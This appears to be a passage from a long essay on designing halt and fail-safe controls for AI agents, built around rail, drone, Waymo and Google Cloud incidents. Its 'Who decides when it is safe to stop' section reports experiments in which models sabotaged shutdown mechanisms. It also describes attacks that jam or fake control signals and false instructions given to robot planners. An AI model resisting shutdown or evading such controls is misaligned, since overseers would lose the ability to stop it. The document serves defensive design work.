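When a carriage fills with smoke in a tunnel, the passengers are usually better off if the train reaches a platform before it stops. British trains have changed to allow for this. According to *The Law of Stop*, a 1933 rule book describes an alarm handle with instructions to pull it to stop the train. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop at once or carry on to the next platform.

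The change made stops safer, but passengers could no longer tell whether the alarm had worked. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers used the alarm. Nobody told them the alarm had been received, and they could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out between the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers left a train that was partly in the tunnel.

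If an agent keeps working after a halt command to reach a safe point, an operator who sees no response may cut the power and cause the damage that the delay was meant to prevent. The gateway should therefore acknowledge the command immediately and report when the agent will stop.

### Lac-Mégantic: a parked train that needed air

On the night of 5 July 2013, a driver parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train began to roll just before one in the morning, reached 65 mph and derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. These details come from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014).

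The train had three kinds of brake:

- The automatic brake, which works on every carriage, comes on when the pressure in the train's air pipe falls. The driver used it to stop and then released it.
- The independent brake works only on the locomotives and needs air pressure to stay on, like Westinghouse's first brake of 1869. The driver left it applied.
- Hand brakes need no air. The driver applied seven, on the locomotives and two other vehicles.

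He then tested the hand brakes without releasing the independent brake, so the test could not show that they were too weak to hold the train. He left one locomotive running to supply air.

That locomotive caught fire after he had gone to his hotel. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air compressor stopped when the engine did, and the independent brake slowly lost pressure.

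| Braking force, in pounds | Before the air leaked | When the train began to roll |
|---|---|---|
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent brake | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 | 146,700 |

The same leak lowered the pressure in the train's air pipe, but too slowly to apply the automatic brake. The valve that senses the fall on each carriage is designed to ignore small fluctuations, so that trains don't brake for no reason. The pressure has to fall by about 3 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute to trigger it. A burst hose would have triggered it, but at Nantes the pressure fell by only about 1 psi a minute, from 94 psi to 32 psi in just under an hour.

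Another protection failed because of its wiring. The locomotive had a safety control that braked the train if the driver stopped responding. Cutting the power to such a device usually applies the brakes too. On this locomotive, somebody had connected it directly to the battery, so it stayed on when the firefighters switched off the breakers. When investigators opened the breakers on eight of the company's locomotives, five did not brake. No rule required locomotives to brake in this situation, so the workshops had no duty to check. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that either of these brake applications would probably have held the train.

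Halting an agent can cause harm that appears only later. Suppose an agent blocks a suspected intruder from a company's network with a firewall rule that lasts an hour, and renews the rule before it expires. If the operator halts the agent, the network stays protected until the rule expires, and then the intruder can get back in. A five-minute shutdown test could miss this. The test has to last longer than anything the agent renews, and nothing else should do the agent's work during the test.

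The slow leak also shows why a monitor should check for gradual changes as well as sudden ones. If messages from the operator arrive slightly later each minute, a gateway that compares each delay with the last may not detect the problem, but a fixed limit on message age would. Some electronically controlled train brakes use a fixed limit too, and apply whenever the pipe pressure drops below 50 psi, however slowly it falls.

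### Controlled stops in plants and machines

A chemical plant may hold material that is hot, under pressure or reacting. Closing a valve or cutting power to a pump can let the reaction run out of control or release toxic gas, so engineers plan the order of a shutdown in advance. *The Law of Stop* describes how sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a limit and a control system then operates valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment protect against failures that the automatic shutdown misses.

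These systems commonly shut down when they lose a signal or power, so they still fail closed, but their designers have chosen the safe position for each valve. For example, a valve that feeds fuel to a reactor might close, while one that supplies cooling water opens.

American law also allows for the danger of an abrupt stop. A court that halts work because of an imminent danger may not bar the people needed to end the work "in a safe and orderly manner". An operator who halts an agent faces the same problem with credentials, since revoking them all at once may remove the ones needed to shut down safely.

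The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut at once | The gateway withdraws every credential immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power is cut | The agent reaches a safe point, and then the gateway withdraws its credentials |
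| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses but keeps its credentials |

A category 0 stop suits a circular saw with a good brake, but it could make a crane drop its load if only electric power holds the load up. Even an escalator needs more than one kind of stop. On the Washington Metro, an ordinary stop brought an escalator to rest gently within 60 inches, while an emergency stop acted at once and could make riders fall. A category 2 stop keeps a machine safe only as long as the power lasts, as was true of the train at Nantes.

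### Drones that lose their link

Aircraft cannot stop in the air and wait for help. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019, its order let aircraft already in flight continue to their "soonest planned landing".

A drone that loses its control link has to get down without instructions. Small drones commonly offer three responses, which the owner chooses before take-off:

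- To hold, the drone hovers where it is, or circles if it has fixed wings. This gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery.
- To return, it climbs to a preset height and flies back to a recorded point, usually where it took off. It may hit something taller than the preset height, and the recorded point is useless if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved.
- To land, it descends where it is, whether a field, a lake or a motorway lies below.

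Designers can have a drone hold first, then return home, and land if it can't get there. The longest it can hold is its remaining flying time, minus the time needed to get home and a reserve. Suppose a drone is 2,400 metres away, flies at 10 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery left. The flight home takes four minutes, so with a five-minute reserve it can hold for 11 minutes. A headwind of 5 metres per second would double the flight home to eight minutes and cut the holding time to seven.

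The drone has to keep making this calculation itself, since nobody can send it a correction. If it also loses satellite positioning, it may be unable to return, and landing where it is may be the least bad choice.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the road, some in junctions.

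The cars were supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it could go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

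A check like this can fail quite suddenly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car sends one request for every ten minutes it spends driving. A hundred cars send ten requests a minute and hardly wait. If 800 cars all kept moving, they would send 80 a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. The queue would grow until about 400 cars were stopped, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. Waymo reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

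In January, a Waymo representative told the state commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026). A city supervisor described video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

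The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake or a fire if they lost contact with remote staff. Waymo, however, attributes the stoppages to a shortage of answers from remote staff, not to a lost connection. A waiting car cannot distinguish the two, because no permission arrives in either case.

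Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the company's operational management had failed, not the cars' software. That seems a fair account of the backlog, but the cars' default made the backlog dangerous, because a car waiting for an answer in a junction can block an ambulance, while one waiting at the kerb does little harm. Some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to move such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

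Waymo paused its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the company apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and acknowledged that emergency crews should not have to move its cars. It said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for those crews. CBT News, a car trade outlet, reported that California's vehicle licensing department was developing rules for companies' remote staff.

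With the software change, cars rely less on confirmation, which moves their default towards failing open. That should reduce the number of stranded cars, but if a car wrongly judges a junction to be clear, a person is now less likely to check its decision. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they don't show whether the change is worth that risk, because an unknown number had a person's approval.

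### What a stopped software agent leaves behind

Stopping can leave a software agent in an unsafe state, even though the agent has no physical momentum. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", and which states are safe depends on the task.

An agent moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one can leave the move half done if it is stopped suddenly. When an agent changes a single database, it can usually wrap the change in a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole, so stopping partway is harmless. A transaction does not normally cover two separate databases. Freezing the agent can be worse than ending its program. If the program ends, its connection closes and the database releases any records the agent had locked. If the program freezes with the connection open, those records may stay locked,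 and nobody else can change them.

Designers can avoid most of this danger by reordering the work. The agent copies all the records while the company still runs on the old database, keeps the copies up to date, checks them, and then switches everyone to the new database in one quick step. The operator can halt the agent at any point before the switch, and the company will carry on with the old database.

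Stopping a trading agent is risky when it has made only one of two linked trades. Suppose it buys £1 million of shares for a company and intends to sell futures contracts to offset any fall in their price. If it is halted before selling the futures, a 2 per cent fall in the shares costs the company £20,000. Many exchanges can cancel a trader's outstanding orders when its connection drops. This stops those orders from being filled, but the company still owns the shares, and the exchange may cancel an order meant to limit the loss. It may be safer to sell the futures first, or to submit both trades as one order if the exchange allows it.

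A third agent watches a hospital patient's oxygen level and calls a nurse if it drops. If this agent stops, no alarm sounds, so the nurses may assume the patient is well. The dead radiation detector that Post described to the railway engineers had the same fault. A separate device should sound an alarm when the agent stops, so that a nurse can take over. If the agent can also adjust the oxygen supply, an operator who distrusts it could remove that power but let it keep monitoring the patient, which is safer than stopping it completely.

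### Finish, undo or hand over

When an agent can't safely stop immediately, it can finish the current step or undo it, and the better choice depends on the step. An agent halfway through copying 1,000 records could either finish in three seconds or delete the copies it has made. Undoing can destroy other people's work if they have edited the copies in the meantime, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

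Either choice takes time, so designers need to set a budget for it in advance. A gateway could respond to a halt as follows:

1. It confirms the halt and refuses any new step.
2. It lets the current step finish or be undone, using only the actions that the designers listed for that purpose.
3. When the step ends or the budget runs out, whichever comes first, it withdraws the agent's credentials.
4. It reports the agent as stopped only after that, and reports any step left incomplete.

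The budget should limit money and the number of actions as well as time. If a batch takes at most six seconds, a ten-second limit might be enough. The designers also need a plan for a step that overruns, such as a separate repair program, with its own credentials, that compares the two databases.

If the link fails and no halt arrives, the agent can use the time left on its lease. Suppose the lease lasts 35 seconds, and the agent starts a batch only if at least eight seconds remain, six for the batch and two as a margin. It then starts its last batch by second 27 and finishes by second 33. When renewals arrive on schedule every ten seconds, at least 25 seconds always remain, so the rule causes no delay. The train follows a similar rule when it needs enough authority to cross a radio hole before entering it.

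This does not work for a step that takes five minutes. The designers would have to divide the step into smaller ones or grant a longer lease, and a longer lease would also let the agent do more after a halt command is lost.

An agent can hand over unfinished work instead of completing it, but only if the person or program taking over is ready. The San Francisco power cut shows how this can go wrong when hundreds of machines need help at once. Staffing for the average number of requests doesn't help if one fault triggers them all. The agent also has to leave a record of what it has done. The design needs a further default in case nobody takes over, just as a drone that can't return home has to land.

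### A small set of emergency actions

Designers can also decide beforehand which few actions remain available when all others are blocked. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a description of the robot's mission, including the permitted actions, objects, places and time limit. A gate outside the model rejects any proposed action that the signed mission does not cover. A second gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both gates approve.

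The authorisation gate fails closed if the mission has expired, a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the check itself breaks down. Because this could leave a robot in a dangerous position, a separate policy can approve a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping movement, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each comes with narrow conditions, because an action that is safe in one situation may be harmful in another. For example, a robot arm crushing somebody's hand should release its grip, but one holding a heavy box above somebody's head should not.

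In one test, the researchers meant to let a robot return to base only if a trusted sensor showed that its battery was low, but they left this condition out of the signed mission. The gate accepted a return to base without such a reading. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The main results come from 240 trials in which the researchers attacked ordinary missions by giving two models false instructions, such as a sign announcing a new destination. The models followed them in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. The trials used descriptions of actions, without a moving robot or a full simulator, and the researchers did not test whether the emergency actions were enough to make a robot safe after it lost contact.

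### Who decides when it is safe to stop

An agent that is allowed to finish safely before it stops can always find a reason to continue, such as another record to check or another trade to balance. This could happen without bad intent, since a model trained to complete tasks may sincerely judge that one more step would leave things tidier.

Experiments give some reason to take the objection seriously. *The Law of Stop* summarises more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The trials were artificial and designed to provoke a conflict. In another group's benchmark of more realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent. This was among the lowest rates for the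 motives tested, but it is still far too high to let the agent decide when it has finished.

Benavoli and colleagues propose making obedience to a stop command take priority over every other goal. They acknowledge that this helps only when the systems around the agent can cope with its sudden stop and make things safe. An agent that stops immediately on command is easier to control, but if it stops partway through moving records, someone else has to deal with the incomplete transfer.

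A fixed time budget answers most of the objection because it takes the decision away from the agent. The designers choose the budget before the task begins, and the gateway starts its own clock when the halt arrives. The agent can't extend the time, start a new step or add to the list of permitted closing actions. If it stalls, it still loses its credentials when the ten seconds run out. The cutoff sometimes causes the damage that the delay was supposed to prevent, so the designers should base the budget on measurements of the slowest steps, plus a margin, and not on the agent's estimate.

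Even ten seconds is too long if the agent's current step is itself the danger. An agent that is deleting the wrong database should not be allowed to finish, and one under an attacker's control could misuse any closing action it can still take. The operator therefore needs two commands, one for a controlled stop and one that withdraws every credential at once. When the link is down, the operator can send neither, and the gateway must follow the rule the designers chose for that task.

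## False stops and attacks on the control link

If an agent fails closed, anyone who can break its control link can stop it. An attacker can do this by cutting a cable or flooding the operator's server with traffic, without stealing a key or cracking any encryption. Encryption protects a message's contents but can't ensure that the message arrives. If the agent fails open instead, the same attacker could keep it running by blocking the operator's halt command.

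A fault in the control system can have the same effect without an attacker, and on a much larger scale. On 17 March 2022, a failure of electronic traffic-control equipment in Poland disrupted 13 of the national railway's 23 regional departments. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports 457 cancelled trains and 1,328 delayed ones.

AI agents may be more exposed, since agents at many companies depend on the same few models. Between July and September 2026, members of the US Congress introduced three bills on stopping or controlling dangerous AI, including one that would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems that might cause a catastrophe. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that using such a switch could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. A false stop of a widely used model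 would cause the same disruption with no danger to justify it.

### Poland's radio-stop

Polish trains have an emergency stop, called radio-stop, that anyone with a suitable radio can trigger. A train applies its emergency brake when it receives certain tones over the railway's analogue radio channel, and the tones carry no proof of who sent them. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who says that "everybody could do this," that the equipment is cheap, and that hobbyists had long shared the method online.

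False signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions over the last weekend of August 2023, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that they had stopped 25 more by early afternoon the following Tuesday. Railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, which suggested sabotage, but Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a leading cybersecurity website's view that a prank was more likely. Police arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, on suspicion of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning of that weekend.

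Ireneusz Merchel, president of PKP PLK, the company that runs the national rail network, played down the danger. In a statement reported in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, he said that misuse of radio-stop was fairly common and delayed passenger trains by anywhere from under a minute to about 15 minutes, but never affected safety. He also said radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events.

Poland's internal security agency, Agencja Bezpieczeństwa Wewnętrznego, took a later case more seriously. Somebody began stopping trains on Wrocław's bridges in March 2024 and continued for more than a year. According to the agency's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, this created a risk of a large-scale disaster. Officers caught a 57-year-old man in the act in April 2025. Merchel was probably right about most false stops, but an attacker can choose to strand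 a full passenger train in a bad place, such as on a bridge.

### Why authentication is not a complete answer

Trains can guard against false stops by checking who sent the signal, as ETCS does with its emergency stops, but this check can also reject genuine stops. If a driver saw a lorry stuck on a level crossing and sent the alarm from a radio whose key had expired the day before, every approaching train would discard the message. The old detonators didn't have this weakness, because they worked no matter who put them on the rail.

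The danger is greatest while a railway is changing its equipment. At one point, Merchel said train companies still had to replace 42 per cent of their radio sets. If trains had then accepted only a new, protected signal, they would have ignored genuine alarms from sets that could send only the old one. If they had accepted both, the attacker could have kept using the old one.

Europe's digital railway radio, GSM-R, avoids false braking by keeping its emergency call separate from the brakes. The call alerts drivers in the area, who then have to act on it. Pawlik (2018), in *Wyzwania eksploatacyjne przejścia od radia analogowego do radia cyfrowego*, explains why the European specification's writers rejected automatic braking across an area. Such braking can stop trains on viaducts or in tunnels and causes a lot of disruption, and railways would have had to rebuild their locomotives and have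 them approved again. The call can also spread through neighbouring radio cells to trains 40 or 50 kilometres away, well outside the danger area.

But the protection now depends on the driver, and Pawlik noted that many Polish drivers wanted to keep the automatic stop. He proposed a "Radiostop 2.0" in which each locomotive would track its own position and brake only inside a defined danger area. A central database would mark places, such as bridges, where braking should not be automatic. A false stop would then affect fewer trains and do less harm, but a train that had its own position wrong might fail to brake for a genuine stop signal.

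In November 2023, the Polish government ordered PKP PLK to tackle the false signals and report its progress monthly. The infrastructure ministry later told parliament in a letter that PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a signal harder to fake, and planned to start studying that signal in 2025 (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Poland could switch off the analogue system only once GSM-R was running, and the ministry could not give a date because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

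GSM-R has since come into use on about 1,500 kilometres of line, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). The company expects it to greatly reduce the risk of false alarms. The full project covers about 13,800 kilometres, so the old tones probably still work on most of the network three years after the August incidents. RailwayPro's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that workers have begun putting up the last mast on one of the country's main routes.

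### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google's cloud services use a program called Service Control to check incoming requests from customers' software. It confirms that a request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service that the customer may use. On 12 June 2025 the program crashed around the world. Google's incident report, which one of its customers reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives the sequence:

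1. On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check. The code could not handle a blank field, but no test revealed this because no existing policy used the new check.
2. At about 10:45 on 12 June, Pacific time, somebody or some process inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Service Control read the policy in each region, crashed, restarted, read it again and crashed again.
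4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used an emergency switch to turn off the faulty check everywhere.
5. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

Google (2025) listed more than 70 affected products, including the service through which customers use its Gemini language models. Machines that customers were already renting kept running. An agent on one of them could have kept computing, but Google would have refused many of its requests. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public report came about an hour after the crashes began.

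Requests failed because Service Control, the program that had to approve them, was not running. Nobody had designed this as a fail-safe stop. Google committed to separating Service Control's functions and making them fail open, so that a broken check would no longer block requests.

That makes sense for a quota. If the check is down for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance, and Google can charge them or correct it afterwards. The £500 cap on the invoice agent is different, because the payments it prevents may go to a fraudster who will not return the money. Failing open would also let an attacker remove the cap by sending something that crashes the check, without having to forge the operator's permission. On the Cambrian line, the computer treated missing speed restrictions as no restrictions, and a spending check that fails open on a blank field would do the same.

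The invoice gateway could still have some checks that fail open. One that limits requests to protect the gateway from overload could do so, as long as the checks for halts, spending and permitted suppliers fail closed. Google's other promises are easier to apply to agents, with some changes:

| Google's undertaking | Use in a gateway that limits agents |
|---|---|
| Copy new policy data gradually and check it on the way | Suitable for looser limits; halts and tighter limits have to spread at once |
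| Keep new code switched off by default and turn it on in stages | Suitable, if the old checks stay in force meanwhile |
| Make programs wait a random, growing time before they retry | Suitable for agents that renew their leases after an outage |
| Keep monitoring and communications working during an outage | Needed so that the operator can see which agents have stopped |

Sending a halt to every gateway at once is less risky than sending an increase in the spending cap that way. If a malformed halt crashes a gateway that fails closed, the agent still stops, as the operator intended. A malformed cap increase could stop every agent for no reason, so it should go to a few gateways first. A gateway that receives a policy it can't read could also keep its previous one until the lease expires, which would leave time to send a corrected version.

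Failing open also has drawbacks, as another Google incident shows. On 18 July 2025, part of a data-centre network lost contact with the system that controls its routes. According to *Google Cloud MAJOR* (2025), a copy of the company's report, the network failed open as designed and kept using its existing routes. At 07:39 engineers saw no effect on customers. Eleven minutes later the network's layout changed, the old routes sent too much traffic over some links, and the network began to lose data.

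### When no proof arrives for a whole epoch

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, May 2026) takes the opposite approach to Google's. It describes a system for agents in hospitals, finance and infrastructure. The part that enforces the rules runs in a protected area of the processor. At regular intervals it must pass an attestation, a check by an outside authority that the approved software and policy are in place. The time between attestations is called an epoch (not the epoch that numbers commands), and it lasts 60 seconds in Sharma's medical example.

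If |*E*| is the length of an epoch, the rule for the current time *t* is

*t* − *t*₍last attestation₎ > |*E*| ⇒ deny every action

The agent then stays halted until attestation succeeds again. Sharma argues that in safety-critical work, halting an agent is always better than letting it act on an old policy.

The epoch also limits how many actions an agent can take under an old policy. Sharma imagines 5,000 agents that together recommend 500,000 drug treatments an hour. If a regulator lowers a safe dose just after an epoch begins, the agents could make about 8,194 recommendations under the old limit in the remaining 59 seconds. A 10-second epoch would reduce that to about 1,250 by the same calculation. But any attestation failure longer than 10 seconds would then stop all 5,000 agents.

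For urgent changes, an emergency signal can force a new attestation before the epoch ends. Sharma notes that an attacker who could fake this signal might overload the system with attestations, and one who could block it would keep the old policy in force. The system therefore requires a valid signature and accepts at most one signal every half epoch. The rate limit protects against overload, but if two genuine emergencies arise ten seconds apart, the second signal may have to wait another 20 seconds.

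The larger weakness, which Sharma acknowledges, is that an attacker who jams the network or corrupts the directory agents use to find the attestation authority can keep every agent in the area halted for as long as the attack lasts. The paper recommends backup sites in other regions and several routes to the authority, measures that "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk.

The evidence for the design addresses whether it blocks forbidden actions, but not how often a hospital would lose its agents. Sharma used a program to explore all 324 states of a small one-agent model, including states with network partitions, and found none in which a forbidden action went ahead. Sharma includes medical monitoring among the uses where halting is preferable, even though a halted monitor raises no alarm.

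### Defences and their limits

With an independent second route to the operator, an attacker has to break both routes, but the second route does not help if the fault is in the data that both carry. Google had a separate copy of Service Control and its database in each region, and the same blank fields crashed every copy. A second route can also keep an agent running by mistake. If an operator tries to halt the agent by ending renewals on the main route but forgets the backup, the backup keeps renewing the lease.

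Another option is a local authority, a server near the agent that can renew permission when the head office is out of reach. The head office might let this server renew the invoice agent's 35-second leases for up to an hour, for payments of no more than £500. The agent could then keep working if a cable between cities were cut. But if a halt command from the head office were lost, the agent might keep running for another hour and 35 seconds unless somebody at the local site stopped it. Each local server also holds a key that an attacker could steal.

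Staggering lease expiry keeps agents from all stopping at once during a short outage. Suppose 1,000 agents have one-hour leases that they renew every half hour, and the operator's server fails for 45 minutes. If all the agents renew at the same moment, their leases also expire together, so either every agent stops or none does. If their renewals are spread evenly over the half hour, none stops in the first 30 minutes and about half have stopped by the end of the outage. This warns staff while many agents are still working. Spreading out renewals also avoids the rush that overloaded Google's database. It doesn't protect against an attack that lasts longer than an hour, because every lease will have expired by then.

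Grace periods give the link time to recover, and British railways use them for lost train radio. After a court gave a suspended sentence to a driver who had passed a signal at danger while using his radio, the drivers' union said it would tell its members to slow to 20 mph after any loss of radio. The regulator considered this disproportionate. Willett, in *On my radio*, describes the rules that the industry then worked out over 14 months:

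- A train with a known radio fault should not enter service.
- A train whose radio fails on the way may continue for up to 75 miles.
- If emergency calls stop working over more than about 10 kilometres of line, trains there may run at up to 100 mph, and at 60 mph once the failure has lasted four hours.

RSSB's *GSM-R Failure* explains that the industry used risk analysis to reach these rules. Willett points out that delays lead to more signals passed at danger, more assaults on staff and more falls.

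The invoice gateway could do something similar. When the lease expires, it could allow payments to known suppliers for ten more minutes, up to £500 each, and then stop. At ten payments a minute, that could still come to £50,000, so the gateway would also need a limit on the total for the whole period, perhaps £5,000. An attacker who blocks a halt also gets the grace period, so it should cover only payments that the operator would accept even after ordering a halt.

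Operators can also require less proof to stop an agent than to restart it. A false stop usually wastes time, whereas a false restart removes the protection. The gateway might accept a stop command from any staff member, even one whose key expired last week, but accept a restart command only from two named managers with current keys. Someone who stole an expired key could then stop payments but not restart them.

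Polish railways work roughly like this. Anyone can send the stop signal, but trains move again only after staff have checked. The attacker still has an advantage, because sending a false signal takes seconds and each check takes minutes. If every halt command identifies its sender, the operator can trace a false one and block the sender's key, at the risk of later rejecting a genuine halt from the key's owner. An immediate stop that anyone can trigger is a poor choice for an agent that would cause harm by halting partway through a step. For that agent, the widely available command should trigger a controlled stop, and an immediate stop should require stronger proof.

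### How operators respond to false stops

People adapt when most stop signals are false. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, Merchel said that as misuse of radio-stop increased, dispatchers and drivers began contacting each other at once, and that trains moved on within minutes if nobody in the area had sent the signal. This procedure is reasonable, but if only one stop in 200 were genuine, staff who assumed that every stop was false would be right 199 times out of 200, and might check less carefully over time. The controllers at Fort Totten had learned to disregard their alarms in much the same way.

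Operators can also make the system stop less often by lengthening the lease, automating the heartbeat, giving the agent a second key or turning the check off. Lengthening the lease can be the right decision, but somebody may do it in a hurry during an outage, without working out how many payments the agent could then make if a halt command were lost.

Direct evidence of this from AI agents is scarce. The closest case is Waymo, which began relying less on remote confirmation after the San Francisco power cut. Google also moved towards failing open after its outage, and browsers had long failed open when revocation checks went unanswered. In each case the company had a sensible argument, and the result was a more permissive system. These cases don't show how often people who run agents bypass a stop without telling anyone, which would be harder to find out.

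Staff sometimes err towards stopping. In December 2024, a fault in British train radio prevented drivers from registering their trains, although emergency calls still worked. The rules allowed the trains to run, but train companies cancelled 552 of them. Willett considers most of that disruption avoidable and concludes that it is "not always safer to stop". Clearer instructions would have helped more than a longer time limit.

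Operators who expect false stops can prepare an official bypass. Like a lease, it should cover one agent and one kind of action, set a total limit, and expire after perhaps an hour. The gateway should record who used it, and it should never override a halt that someone actually ordered. The bypass must also be quick to use. Google's emergency switch existed before the outage, but engineers still needed 40 minutes to identify the fault and apply the switch everywhere. If the official bypass for the invoice agent takes that long, and pasting an old bank key into the agent's settings takes two minutes, staff under pressure will probably paste the key, which may stay there long after the outage ends.

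## Choosing the default for each kind of action

An outage that justifies stopping an agent's payments may not justify stopping it from reading invoices. Most agents do several kinds of work, so a single default will be too strict for some of it and too lax for the rest. Designers can instead choose a default for each kind of action and have the enforcement point apply it when messages stop arriving over the control link.

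### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent sets prices in an American online shop and its control link fails. Let *p* be the chance that the operator has sent a halt that did not get through, *H* the harm of missing that halt, and *C* the cost of stopping when nobody asked for it. The agent should stop if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the operator needs to halt this agent about once every 1,000 hours, perhaps because it has started selling $900 phones for $9. Each missed halt would cost the shop $1 million. If the agent stopped for no reason, prices would stay where they are and the shop would lose $200 in sales.

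In a half-hour outage, the chance that the operator needs a halt is 1 in 2,000. Continuing therefore has an expected loss of $500, against $200 for stopping, so the agent should stop, even though 1,999 out of 2,000 such stops will be false. Continuing would be the better default if a false stop cost more than $500 or a missed halt cost less than $400,000.

When an outage starts, its length is unknown. The expected loss from letting the agent continue grows by about $17 a minute and after 12 minutes reaches $200, the cost of stopping the agent. If the gateway waits 12 minutes and then stops the agent, a shorter outage costs as little as possible. A longer one costs $400 ($200 in expected loss and $200 for the stop), which is twice the cost of stopping immediately. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many more days they will ski can rent until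 the total rent equals the price of a pair of skis, then buy, and will never pay more than double the lowest possible cost.

The $1 million figure assumes that a late halt does as much damage as no halt, but many kinds of harm build up more slowly. Suppose another agent writes product descriptions and goes wrong just as often, and each minute it runs after that produces errors that cost $20 to repair. In a half-hour outage, the halt would be 15 minutes late on average, so the expected loss is a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $300 repair bill, or 15 cents. This loss grows with the square of the outage's length, because a longer outage makes a missed halt both more likely and later. The outage would have to last about 18 hours for the expected loss to reach $200.

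### When the emergency breaks the link

An outage can be evidence of an emergency, although we have so far calculated as if the two were unrelated. For example, phones priced at $9 may attract so many customers that they overload the shop's network and the halt cannot get through.

Suppose that in 1,000 hours there is one emergency, along with ten unrelated outages that last half an hour each. The table shows what happens if some emergencies also cut the link.

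| Emergencies that cut the link | Chance that an outage hides a needed halt | Expected loss from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 670 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 96 | $10,400 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 21 | $48,000 |

If one emergency in ten cuts the link, the expected loss is about 20 times higher than if none does. Waiting 12 minutes then no longer makes sense, because most of the risk is present from the first minute.

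The more reliable the link, the more likely it is that an outage means an emergency. If unrelated outages happened only once in 10,000 hours, and one emergency in ten still cut the link, emergencies would cause about half of all outages. The expected loss from continuing through an outage would then be about $500,000. When the operator has announced an outage in advance, its cause is known, so the chance of an emergency falls back to about 1 in 2,000. That is still high enough to justify stopping the pricing agent for half an hour.

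An attacker who wants the agent to keep running can choose when to cut the link, so past outages are weak evidence of whether the current one is blocking a stop command.

### Where the rule breaks down

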